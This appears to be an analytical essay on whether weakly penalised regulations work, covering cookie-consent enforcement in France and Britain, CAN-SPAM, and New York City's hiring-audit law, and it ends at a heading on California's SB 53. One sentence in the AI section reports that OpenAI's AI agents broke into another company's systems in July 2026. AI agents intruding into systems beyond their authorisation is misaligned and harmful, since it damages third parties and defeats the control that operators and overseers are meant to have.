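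Stricter breach laws worked no better than lenient ones. Romanosky and colleagues counted a law as strict if it required notice after smaller incidents, covered every kind of organisation and let individuals sue. A right to sue adds to the cost of a breach, so under the deterrence model it should have helped. But the researchers tested these features together and didn't test the size of the penalty, so the result is only weak evidence against deterrence. More than a decade later, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (2024), a paper on whether breach laws work through reputation, still called their effectiveness "far from settled".

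## What did cookie-consent rules achieve before and after large fines?

Europe's cookie rule quickly led websites to add consent banners, but for years it did little to reduce tracking or make refusing easy. Buttons for refusing all cookies became much more common in 2022, just after France fined Google €150 million for not offering one. The timing suggests that the large fine worked, but hundreds of Britain's biggest websites later fixed their banners after a regulator contacted them without fining any of them, when its maximum fine for breaking the cookie rule was still £500,000.

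### The rule and its first penalties

A cookie is a small file that a website saves in a visitor's browser. Some cookies remember a language setting or a shopping basket. Others come from advertising companies whose code runs on many websites, which lets those companies see what a person reads and choose ads to match.

The EU first regulated online tracking in 2002. Since a 2009 amendment, websites have had to ask for informed consent before using cookies to profile people, according to *4 Years of EU Cookie Law* (Trevisan, Traverso and colleagues, 2019). In May 2018, the GDPR raised the standard by requiring that users have a real choice and give consent through a clear action.

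Each country set its own penalties. Britain's maximum was £500,000, and the ICO could fine a website only for a serious breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Unlawful cookies* (2026) explains. An unwanted advertising cookie would seldom cause either. France put its cookie rule in its data protection law, which still capped fines at €150,000.

The CNIL inspected websites at the end of 2014, a year after recommending how to comply. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *French Data Protection Authority Issues Report on Cookie Inspections* (2015) reports that the sites generally didn't tell visitors enough about cookies or get consent before setting them.

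### More banners, much the same tracking

*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) followed websites as the GDPR took effect. The researchers examined the 500 most popular sites in each EU country by hand, according to *CookieEnforcer* (2022), a paper on software that reads cookie banners. By late May 2018, 62.1 percent of European sites showed a cookie notice, 16 percent more than in January, and 84.5 percent had a privacy policy. Nearly three-quarters of the sites that already had a policy had just updated it. But the amount of tracking hadn't changed, The Register (2018) reported, and the researchers warned that the notices could give people a false sense of privacy.

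Sanchez-Rola, Dell'Amico and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Opt Out Yet?*, found cookies that could identify users on more than 90 percent of the websites they studied after the GDPR took effect. These cookies aren't necessarily illegal, because users may have agreed to them. Trevisan and colleagues measured a clearer breach, the installation of profiling cookies before the visitor consents. Their tool, CookieCheck, automatically detected this on 49 percent of the sites they tested.

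Many websites get their banners from consent management platforms, companies that supply ready-made consent software. *CookieEnforcer* reports that Matte, Bielova and Santos compared the choices users made with the choices this software stored, and found suspected violations. Visitors can't detect this kind of violation, because the banner looks the same whether or not the site respects a refusal.

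Even the banners that users saw were often defective. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the banners that leading consent platforms supplied to Britain's 10,000 most popular websites, according to *Cookiescanner* (2023). Only 11.8 percent met the minimum requirements that the researchers drew from European law, according to the technology site nextpit. Banner design matters to sites that sell advertising because it affects how many visitors consent. In an experiment cited by *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025), removing the opt-out button from a banner's first screen raised consent by about 23 percent.

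These studies used different samples, so their percentages don't form a trend. But they agree that cookie notices spread within months, while tracking changed much less.

### Why websites stopped at the banner

Lawyers and sociologists call this paper compliance: meeting the visible form of a rule without changing the conduct it targets. Simple deterrence can explain much of it. A banner costs little and anyone can see when it is missing, whereas cutting back on tracking reduces advertising revenue and few visitors can tell whether a site has done it.

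The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar pattern in American civil rights law. Employers with vague duties not to discriminate set up policies, offices and complaint procedures, and judges came to treat these as evidence of compliance, whether or not they reduced discrimination. The law professor Ari Waldman argued that privacy law was developing in the same way, as companies passed their duties to compliance staff and software vendors who treated them mainly as documentation tasks.

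Cookie banners partly fit Waldman's argument. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of European websites using a consent platform rose from 12 percent in 2018 to 40 percent in 2024. Using one didn't guarantee a lawful banner. In 2024, 55 percent of sites using the platform Cookiebot offered a way to reject cookies, compared with 13 percent of those using Cookies Consent and 27 percent of sites with no platform. Website owners could change the platforms' settings, and many evidently chose to leave out the reject option.

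Edelman's account goes further than deterrence because it predicts that officials will eventually accept the paperwork. In France they didn't.

### Google's missing button

The table shows how Google responded to successive CNIL penalties. It draws on the CNIL's *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2021-023 of 31 December 2021* (2021), the Conseil d'État's *Advertising cookies*, and the CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025). The date of the new banner comes from a Google product manager's post, *New cookie choices in Europe* (Adhya, 2022).

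| Date | What the CNIL did | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Inspected google.fr, which set seven cookies as soon as a visitor arrived, four of them only for advertising | Changed its practices in August, but still didn't explain clearly what its cookies were for |
| December 2020 | Fined Google €100 million and ordered it to explain its cookies and how to refuse them | Added the explanation by April 2021, without a refuse button |
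| February 2021 | Wrote that Google should put an "I refuse" button next to "I accept" | Left the button out |
| December 2021 | Fined Google €150 million and ordered it to make refusing as easy as accepting | Began adding a "Reject all" button in April 2022 |
| September 2025 | Fined Google €325 million over ads in Gmail and cookies in the sign-up process for accounts | Had made refusing personalised ads as easy as accepting them at sign-up in October 2023 |

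Google did what each binding order specified and little more. When the CNIL checked google.fr and youtube.com in June 2021, a visitor could accept cookies with one click but needed at least five to refuse them. The Conseil d'État had approved the principle that refusing should be as simple as accepting in June 2020, and the February letter had described the button. Google still argued that no law required the two to be equally simple and that the CNIL couldn't create new duties through guidelines.

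The second fine was large by the standards of privacy law, but Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in that much revenue about every eight and a half hours in 2020. The CNIL used a better measure, Alphabet's annual profit from France, which it estimated at €580–640 million. The fine was about a quarter of that.

The order also carried a penalty of €100,000 for each day that Google was late, or €36.5 million a year. Paying this would be cheaper than complying if a refuse button cut Google's French profit by more than about 6 percent. A cut of that size was possible, because the CNIL cited industry figures in which consent on computers fell from 70 to 55 percent in spring 2021, as French sites began asking for it explicitly. However, not all of Google's revenue depends on cookies. The CNIL could also fine Google again, up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover, which would be about $3.6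 billion for a group with Alphabet's revenue.

The threat of larger fines probably mattered to Google. Google's Adhya credited updated guidance from regulators in six countries and "specific direction" from the CNIL, but a company is unlikely to say publicly that it gave in to a fine. Google then extended the button to the rest of the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, where the French order didn't apply. SecurityWeek reported that Facebook, which the CNIL fined €60 million over the same problem, added a button labelled "only allow essential cookies", and that the regulator declared Facebook had complied with its order.

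Google's new banner was for people who weren't signed in, though, and its account sign-up process still made personalised ads harder to refuse than to accept. Google fixed that more than a year after the privacy group None of Your Business (noyb) complained to the CNIL in August 2022. The CNIL called Google negligent, given its two earlier fines.

### What happened on other websites

Dimova and colleagues used web archives to reconstruct 11,364 websites in 30 European countries on 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024. They then used software to find the cookie banners and classify their buttons. On the 2,479 sites where the software found a banner throughout, the share with both an accept and a reject option rose from 3 to 31 percent. The software missed nearly half of the banners that people could find by hand, so these figures are more reliable for the trend than for the true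 level.

Reject options spread fastest in 2022 and again from December 2023 to September 2024. In France, they increased sharply by March 2022, within three months of the €150 million fine, and again by September 2022, after Google had announced its new banner. The researchers saw no comparable increase after the CNIL published a recommendation in January 2020 or after its grace period ended in March 2021. That is hard to reconcile with the CNIL's statement in its Google decision that hundreds of thousands of website owners had already complied. The French result is tentative because it rests on only 81 sites. One of the researchers also works at the CNIL.

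The CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) describes 125 online checks that led to 94 orders to comply. The orders came in three waves, the last in December 2021, the same month as Google's fine. The CNIL closed these cases once the websites had fixed the problem. A site owner who added a button in early 2022 might have been reacting to Google's fine, to an order or to news of other sites' orders.

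The CNIL also found that tracking had fallen. It counted the third-party cookies, usually from advertising companies and other outside services, that France's 1,000 most popular websites set before visitors made any choice. Between January 2021 and August 2022, the share of sites setting more than six fell from 24 to 12 percent, and the share setting none rose from 20 to 29 percent. This is better evidence than a count of buttons because it measures the conduct the rule is meant to change. But the CNIL was evaluating its own work and had no comparison group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

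Comparing countries gives little evidence that fines led websites to add a reject option to their cookie banners. In Dimova and colleagues' data for September 2024, an average of 33 percent of banners had a reject option in the nine countries with no recorded fines, compared with 31 percent in the fourteen countries with fines.

| Country | Recorded cookie cases | Total fines | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 |
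|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | None recorded | 61% |
| Austria | 19 | None recorded | 44% |
| Spain | 74 | €37 million | 43% |
| Slovakia | None recorded | None recorded | 43% |
| France | 43 | €645 million | 42% |
| Poland | 2 | €40,000 | 20% |

The comparison probably understates the effect of fines, because a French fine can change a website in Denmark, as Google's did. The researchers didn't test the size of fines. They found that compliance was higher in countries with more cases (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match) and in countries whose regulator had published guidance (0.62). Guidance may partly be a sign of an active regulator or a public that cares about privacy, so the stronger correlation doesn't prove that guidance works better than enforcement.

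### Britain's letters

In November 2023 the ICO instead wrote to the companies behind 53 of Britain's 100 most visited websites, giving them 30 days to make refusing all advertising cookies as easy as accepting them. It also promised an update in January with details of companies that hadn't addressed its concerns (ICO, *Commissioner warns UK's top websites to make cookie changes*, 2023). The ICO (2024) reported that by the end of January, 38 of the 53 had changed their banners and four more had promised to do so within a month. It said that many organisations that hadn't received a letter had also made changes.

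By January 2025 the ICO had raised concerns with 134 of the top 200 sites (ICO, 2025), and by July it had written to all of the top 1,000 (ICO, *Online tracking strategy update*, 2025). It tested whether sites set advertising cookies before visitors could choose, whether refusing was as easy as accepting, and whether sites set the cookies after a refusal. In December, the ICO (2025) announced that 979 of the 1,000 had passed, 415 without any intervention and 564 after first failing. Where letters didn't work, it had opened investigations and, in 17 cases, issued preliminary enforcement notices. By spring 2026 the number passing had reached 992, according to SCL's *ICO issues online tracking strategy update*. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Time to spring clean your digital marketing* described this as change "with no fines required".

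Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, but the new maximum fine for cookie breaches, £17.5 million or 4 percent of global turnover, took effect only on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). Websites that changed in late 2025 might have done so in anticipation of the higher maximum. This is a less likely explanation for the 38 that changed within three months in the winter of 2023–24, though Hill Dickinson's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2026) notes that some of the reforms date from proposals made in 2021.

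A more serious complication is that the £500,000 cap applied to the cookie rule but not to general data protection law, which companies must also obey when they use personal data collected through cookies. That law has had a turnover-based maximum fine since 2018. The ICO's letters warned of enforcement under "data protection law", so a careful company could have feared a much larger fine, although Mishcon de Reya observed that the ICO had shown little appetite for enforcing the cookie rule.

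It is also unclear how much tracking the letters stopped. Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations* quotes an outside study, done after the ICO's announcement, that found most of the biggest British brands had banners that didn't block anything. The two results may differ because the ICO tested only advertising cookies and a different set of sites. If the outside study is right, many of the new buttons also comply only on paper.

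### Size, attention or clarity?

Clear guidance alone doesn't explain when companies complied. The CNIL had been saying since July 2019 that refusing must be as easy as accepting, and the ICO had issued clear guidance before it sent any letters, yet 53 of Britain's top 100 websites needed a warning. Clarity mattered more once a regulator was acting against a particular company, because it determined what the company fixed. Google added an explanation when the CNIL ordered one, and a refuse button when the CNIL ordered that. Clear guidance was also lacking across Europe as a whole, since regulators disagreed about the button and Italy's regulator, by Dimova and colleagues' reading, discouraged giving both options equal prominence.

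The size of the fine explains part of Google's behaviour, because the company had ignored a polite letter that described exactly what to do. But the €100 million fine in 2020 was two-thirds as large as the 2021 fine, and no wave of refuse buttons followed it. The main difference is that the 2021 fine was for the missing button. Other website owners could learn from it that the CNIL would punish that omission, and they would have learned the same from a smaller fine if it had made the news.

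The best explanation for why ordinary websites fixed their cookie banners is that they became sure someone was checking them. The campaign group noyb can't fine websites, but it can ask a regulator to. In May 2021, it filed complaints against 500 websites that used banners from OneTrust, one of the biggest consent platforms, after contacting the owners directly. By August, 42 percent had fixed the problems, according to Dimova and colleagues.

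This is partly ordinary deterrence. If a letter raises a company's estimate of the chance of a £500,000 fine from 1 to 50 percent, the expected penalty rises from £5,000 to £250,000. That could persuade a site to add a refuse button if doing so would lose it £100,000 a year, but not if it would lose £1 million. Some of the 38 sites probably faced losses of the larger size, and those sites may have worried more about the ICO naming them or about the larger fines in data protection law. We can't separate these motives using the British evidence.

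Monitoring websites also took little effort, because a regulator can test a thousand home pages from its own office. Tracking in a mobile app can take much longer to punish. The CNIL inspected the app of the French retailer Fnac in March 2024, after a complaint from noyb, and found a tracker that collected people's browsing history without their consent, according to the CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application*. *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the app, which 37,400 people used each day, kept sending data after they refused. The CNIL fined Fnac in October 2026, more than two and a half years after the inspection.

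## Did anti-spam laws reduce spam?

Researchers could not detect any effect of the main American anti-spam law on the amount of spam. Most spammers ignored its rules, while well-known retailers followed nearly all of them. Both groups faced the same maximum penalty, but the authorities could easily find the retailers, and the retailers had customers to lose.

### What the CAN-SPAM Act requires

The Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing Act, or CAN-SPAM, took effect on 1 January 2004. It allows marketers to send unsolicited commercial email if they follow its conditions, and it overrides state laws written specifically against spam (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

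A sender must give accurate "from" and routing information, write an honest subject line, identify the message as an advertisement and include a postal address. It must also offer a way to unsubscribe and honor each request within ten business days. According to the FTC's guide for businesses, both the company whose product appears in the email and the company that sent it can be liable.

The FTC, the Justice Department, state attorneys general and internet providers can all sue, but people who receive spam can't. *Ten Years of CAN-SPAM*, a review by the email-filtering company Cloudmark, says that neither law enforcement nor the big internet providers have the resources to pursue every spammer.

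In 2005 a court could impose a civil penalty of up to $11,000 per violation, according to the FTC's report to Congress, *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005). The maximum is now $53,088. Each unlawful email counts as a separate violation, so sending a million of them could in theory have cost $11 billion in 2005. California's courts haven't yet decided whether penalties under SB 53 multiply in the same way.

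Actual penalties have been far smaller than the law allows. In 2005 the government settled four cases over sexually explicit spam for a little over $1.1 million in total, the maximum for about 100 emails. The largest penalty so far is the $2.95 million that the FTC imposed on the security-camera company Verkada in August 2024, according to Adaptive Security's *CAN-SPAM Act Requirements* (2026). That is the maximum for fewer than 60 emails. A company that looked only at the statute would greatly overestimate its likely penalty.

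### Did spam change after 2004?

Kigerl (2009), in *CAN SPAM Act*, analysed 2.07 million archived spam emails sent from 1998 to 2008 to "bait" addresses, which existed only to attract spammers. He found no significant change in the volume of spam when the law took effect.

Kigerl's study makes a dramatic effect unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate or gradual one. Spam in the archive was growing by about 7 percent a month, and the model in effect looked for a sudden rise or fall in January 2004. It estimated a fall of about 12 percent, with a margin of error from a 55 percent fall to a 69 percent rise.

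Kigerl also used software to check whether the emails followed some of the law's rules.

| Feature of the spam | Change after the law | How well the software matched a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a way to unsubscribe | Down 5 points, not statistically significant | Very well |
| Gives a postal address | Up 0.2 points, not statistically significant | Fairly well |
| Subject line matches the content | Down 9 points, from 81 percent | Poorly |

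The fall in accurate subject lines had begun in 2002, so the law probably didn't cause it. Spammers may have learned that a misleading subject line gets more people to open an email.

Other evidence suggests that spammers ignored the rules. Kigerl describes an audit by Grimes (2007), who checked more than 1,100 commercial emails six months after the law took effect and another sample two years later. The share that met the requirements he tested fell from 14.3 to 5.7 percent. The second sample came from fewer email accounts, so part of the fall may reflect a different mix of messages. Grimes also had no emails from before the law for comparison. InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'* also reports low compliance. In data from MX Logic, another filtering company, the share of spam that complied never exceeded 7 percent and stayed below 1 percent throughout 2006.

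### Fines, trials and prison

A law can have little effect at first and still work once prosecutors use it. In *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act*, Kigerl (2015) extended the archive to 5.5 million emails and compared the amount of spam each month with news reports of enforcement. Spam was lower in the month after more trials or convictions, but fines made no difference.

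More news stories about detained spammers were associated with more spam, but more total days in detention were associated with less. Kigerl suspects that short detentions made the punishment look trivial and emboldened other spammers. Parents in the Haifa day-care study may also have seen their small fine as trivial.

These findings are only suggestive. Kigerl tested thirteen measures of enforcement, according to the abstract of *Deterring Spammers*, the journal article behind his summary. With that many independent measures, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual threshold would be about even. He found several effects, but prosecutors may also have been busiest in months when spam was falling for other reasons.

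Kigerl thinks fines failed because many spammers earned enough to pay them. Other fines failed because the spammer couldn't pay. In 2005, the FTC won a $230,000 judgment but suspended all but $20,000 of it for that reason. Most spammers also had little reason to expect a fine. Kigerl's earlier article cites an estimate that the authorities catch only 5 percent of cybercriminals. At that rate, the expected penalty from a $100,000 fine is $5,000.

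Robert Soloway's case shows how little some spammers feared the law. *Does the punishment fit the crime?* (Martin, 2008) reports that Soloway, a known spammer since 1999, sent more than 50,000 emails an hour even after the authorities had investigated him. In 2008 a court sentenced him to 47 months in prison for fraud, spamming and tax evasion, and fined him a little over $700,000.

Enforcement may also have moved some spam abroad. Kigerl (2016), in *Email spam origins*, found that more trials and media attention predicted less spam linked to the United States. The largest effect was on American domain names, which spammers can replace with domains registered in other countries.

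### Filters and hosting firms

Americans saw less spam after the law took effect. America Online reported that its members received 75 percent less in 2004 than in 2003. The share of email users who told the Pew Research Center that spam annoyed them fell from 77 to 67 percent in the law's first year.

Better filters explain most of this. When FTC staff posted new email addresses online in 2005 to attract spam, the filters at two free email services blocked 86 and 95 percent of it. Businesses spent almost $1 billion on anti-spam products in 2004, up from $300 million a year earlier. Spammers kept sending more. Kigerl cites figures showing that spam rose from 45 percent of all email in 2003 to 97 percent by 2009, though the figures come from different sources.

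The FTC wrote in its report to Congress that changes in the amount of spam couldn't show whether the Act worked, because they were mainly due to filters and spammers' tactics. It instead counted a rule as effective if legitimate companies had adopted it or if it made spammers easier to sue, so a rule could be counted as effective even if spam increased. Yet the FTC's press release about the report said that rigorous law enforcement "had a deterrent effect on spammers".

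The rules did make spammers easier to sue. Of the FTC's first 20 cases under the Act, 18 included a charge that the sender had given no postal address or a fake one. Proving that an address is missing takes much less work than proving that an advertisement is a fraud.

Cutting off the companies that hosted spammers had a much clearer effect than the CAN-SPAM Act. In November 2008, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose customers controlled large networks of hijacked computers. Spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds almost overnight, while no comparable drop occurred when CAN-SPAM took effect. Spam recovered over the following months as the spammers found new hosts.

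There is little sign that the law helped indirectly by giving email providers a shared definition of what to block, or in McAdams's terms, a focal point. Some providers told the FTC that they refused more than 80 percent of incoming email before reading it, because it came from computers with a record of sending spam. In June 2004, a group of technology companies agreed on common practices, such as limiting how many emails one customer could send, but these dealt with how spam travelled, not with whether it was legal. Providers can also block unwanted advertisements that comply with the Act.

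Congress could have written a definition that filters could use. The FTC considered requiring advertisers to put "ADV" in their subject lines, but a majority of its commissioners declined to recommend it. According to the FTC, Commissioner Jon Leibowitz dissented because he thought a label would help people sort email from legitimate marketers, though he expected it to have only a minor effect on fraudulent spam.

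### Countries that required consent

Australia, the Netherlands and Canada went further than the United States by generally requiring companies to get people's consent before sending them marketing email. The numbers in all three countries were encouraging afterwards.

Australia's Spam Act took effect in April 2004, with penalties of up to A$1.1 million a day for companies that kept breaking it. In 2006 a court ordered a Perth company, Clarity1, and its director to pay a total of A$5.5 million. Australia dropped off the security company Sophos's list of the dozen countries that relayed the most spam. The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, had only five full-time staff working on spam, but the European Commission credited it in 2006 with cutting Dutch spam by 85 percent.

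Canada's anti-spam law took effect in July 2014 and allows penalties of up to C$10 million per violation for a company. An email-filtering company then measured 37 percent less spam coming from Canada and 29 percent less total email reaching Canadians. The drop in total email suggests that lawful businesses trimmed their mailing lists, since the law gave them a reason to stop emailing people who had never agreed to receive their messages.

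Most of these figures measure where spam came from, which is a poor guide to what a law achieved. The FTC reported estimates that spammers sent 60 to 80 percent of spam through hijacked computers, so a country's share of the world's spam depends heavily on how many of its computers are infected. That share can fall because internet providers have secured their networks, while people in the country may receive just as much spam from elsewhere.

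Spam can fall without a law, so a drop after a law takes effect needs to be compared with trends in countries that don't have one. A Canadian survey published in March 2005 found that spam was falling for the first time in four years. Canada's anti-spam law didn't take effect until nine years later. The early Dutch and Australian laws arrived at the same time as better filters, so some of the improvement there would probably have happened anyway.

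### The companies that obeyed

Kigerl's archive can't show how ordinary businesses responded to CAN-SPAM, because a retailer that emails only its own customers would never write to a bait address. To test these businesses, FTC staff used three new accounts to sign up for marketing emails from 100 leading online retailers, waited six weeks and then asked the retailers to stop. The table compares the results with the spam in Grimes's audits.

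| Requirement | Leading retailers, 2005 | Commercial spam, 2004 | Commercial spam, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to unsubscribe | All retailers that sent email | 36% had one that worked | 12% had one that worked |
| A postal address | 94% of emails | 34% | 10% |
| Stopping when asked | 89% of retailers, for all three accounts | Not tested | Not tested |

Retailers might have done much of this without the law. The FTC acknowledged that the unsubscribe rules codified what legitimate companies were already doing. The postal address requirement is better evidence that the law had an effect. A private survey found a postal address in only 56 percent of leading retailers' emails in January 2004, the law's first month, compared with 94 percent in the FTC's sample about a year later. The earlier survey may have included emails that were exempt from the rule, such as receipts, which would exaggerate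 the rise. Anyone could check whether an email included an address, and an industry representative told the FTC that the requirement had caused legitimate senders no undue pain.

Deterrence can explain why retailers complied and spammers didn't. A retailer puts its name on every email, so its chance of being caught is high, and the penalty could grow with each message. Enforcers also pursued companies that broke the rules by accident. The FTC charged the email marketing firm Yesmail after its spam filter threw away some unsubscribe requests, so the firm kept emailing those people.

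Fear of a fine doesn't explain why many retailers did more than the law required. In a survey that NonProfit PRO describes, more than 86 percent honoured unsubscribe requests within three days, although the law allows ten business days, and 4 percent broke the law. An audit of the top 200 online retailers by the non-profit Online Trust Alliance found that 70 percent followed at least eight of its ten recommended unsubscribe practices, while 10 percent were violating the American and Canadian laws.

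Reputation and self-interest better explain the extra effort. People who can't easily unsubscribe tend to click "report spam", and NonProfit PRO warns that these complaints make it harder for a company's other emails to get through. Customers and email providers impose this reputational sanction without a regulator. It doesn't work on spammers who send from hijacked computers under false names, because they have no reputation to damage.

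Spammers could also fake the signs of a law-abiding company. The filtering company Brightmail said it had seen bogus postal addresses and unsubscribe links in spam for years, because they helped messages get past simple filters. An unsubscribe link was therefore almost no evidence that a sender was legitimate. In an October 2003 survey, 83 percent of people said they would delete or ignore unsolicited email from an unknown sender, and only 4 percent said they would reply or try to unsubscribe. Many people believed that unsubscribing would show spammers that an address was in use. The FTC had tested more than 200 of these links in 2002 and found that most didn't work, but that using them didn't bring more spam.

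If CAN-SPAM had an expressive effect, it was mostly to make good habits more uniform among companies with reputations to protect. It gave them a common deadline and a short list of things to put in every email, but it didn't require them to email fewer people. An email marketing firm cited by the FTC found that 71 percent of the companies it studied in 2005 ran regular email campaigns, up from 30 percent in 2002. Email marketing would have grown without the law, but by explaining how to send unsolicited advertisements properly, the law may also have reassured companies that sending them was acceptable.

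## What have the first AI laws with small fines achieved?

In the best early count, about one employer in twenty had published the bias audit that New York City's law on hiring software requires, and the city barely enforced the law. California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the state appears not to have sought any fines under it. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, and the Attorney General later sued under older, broader laws.

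### What New York City requires of employers

Many employers use software to score or screen job applicants, and the software may favour some groups over others. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

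The audit centres on the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 50 and 40 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to suspect discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

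Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the number, just as a developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak safety framework and following it.

The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so an employer can't work out how much it could be fined.

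That sum is tiny for a large company, but an audit is cheap too. If an audit cost $20,000, an employer facing the full $547,500 would save money by complying whenever the chance of a penalty was above about 4 percent. So a company that only weighed costs and gains might well have obeyed this law if the city had checked for compliance.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For the *Null Compliance* study, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. Acting as job seekers, they spent up to half an hour on each employer. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 of the 391 had published both.

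The sample probably makes employers look more compliant than they were, because the researchers drew it from companies that hired Cornell graduates, leading providers of internships, and employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study. But the count of notices may be too low, because students didn't submit applications and some employers notify only people who apply.

Consumer Reports also emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them and two sent audits. The other said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, in order to comply. That employer changed its conduct because of the law, though nobody knows whether people treated its applicants more fairly than the software would have.

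### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The city's rules cover a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment, meaning that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that a company could use AI to analyse a candidate's voice and body language and escape the law by giving a couple of other factors equal weight. Two employers using identical software could have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

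A missing audit therefore doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may have hidden a bad result. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't tell which of the others are breaking the law, a problem the researchers call null compliance.

Local Law 144 has no clear rule that a job applicant can see an employer break. This weakens any effect the law has through reputation, because a breach makes a company look bad only if other people know about it.

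Applicants also had trouble finding the audits that did exist. Students often failed to find one after opening 17 to 19 pages of an employer's website. Some employers put theirs in the page footer, and others in a list of frequently asked questions or a downloadable file. Few applicants were therefore likely to notice if a careful employer published an audit to stand out.

### When publishing costs more than the fine

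An employer that publishes a ratio below 0.8 gives evidence to any rejected applicant who wants to sue. *Null Compliance* suggests lawyers may advise clients that breaking Local Law 144 is less risky than creating that evidence.

Simple arithmetic supports such advice. Suppose publishing a bad ratio adds a 5 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost $5 million. The expected cost of complying is then $250,000, or $270,000 with the $20,000 audit. The chance of paying the full year's fine would have to be about 49 percent to outweigh that. The expected fine has to exceed the cost of complying, which for a disclosure law includes the cost of whatever others do with the information, such as suing.

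Some evidence suggests that employers think this way. Of the 386 impact ratios the researchers collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that had shown low ratios in two demographic areas. It didn't reply to the researchers, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

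However, employers didn't hide every bad result. Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, and 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Low ratios could still be rare. The earlier reports held about thirty ratios each, so even if only 2 percent of ratios were low, about half of all reports could contain one.

Many of the audits were also poor. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. Some audits used randomly generated applicant scores, which can't show how a tool treats real people. Such audits comply with the law only on paper, much like cookie banners that don't stop tracking.

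Compliance may also have faded. The law requires a new audit every year that the tool is in use, but Gerchick and colleagues found follow-ups in 2024 to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some employers may have dropped their tools, and a few new audits may not have been due when the search ended. Still, students in the Bonn experiment also obeyed a weakly enforced rule less as the rounds went by.

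### The city hardly checked

The department relied on complaints, but applicants seldom know that software rejected them, let alone that the employer should have audited it. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints at the time of publication.

In a December 2025 audit of the law's first two years, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

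The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had taken the 32 names from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. It therefore mostly ignored employers that had posted nothing, so an employer could lower its chance of a penalty by ignoring the law completely.

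*Null Compliance* blamed the law, saying it gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The comptroller concluded that the department could have looked for violations on its own but rarely did.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first claim is hard to refute because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to study why complaints were so rare, to search for violations beyond complaints, or to investigate all of the potential violations the comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt still expect firmer enforcement, but they write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers are worried. DCI had produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

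The city may now do more to enforce the law. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. If many more audits appear while the fine stays the same, that will be good evidence that weak detection was holding back compliance.

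A larger fine would have done little in the first two years. If the chance of a penalty was one in a thousand, the expected penalty was at most about $550 a year for one continuing violation. A fine ten times larger would have raised that to about $5,500, still much less than a $20,000 audit.

### What SB 53 added to voluntary promises

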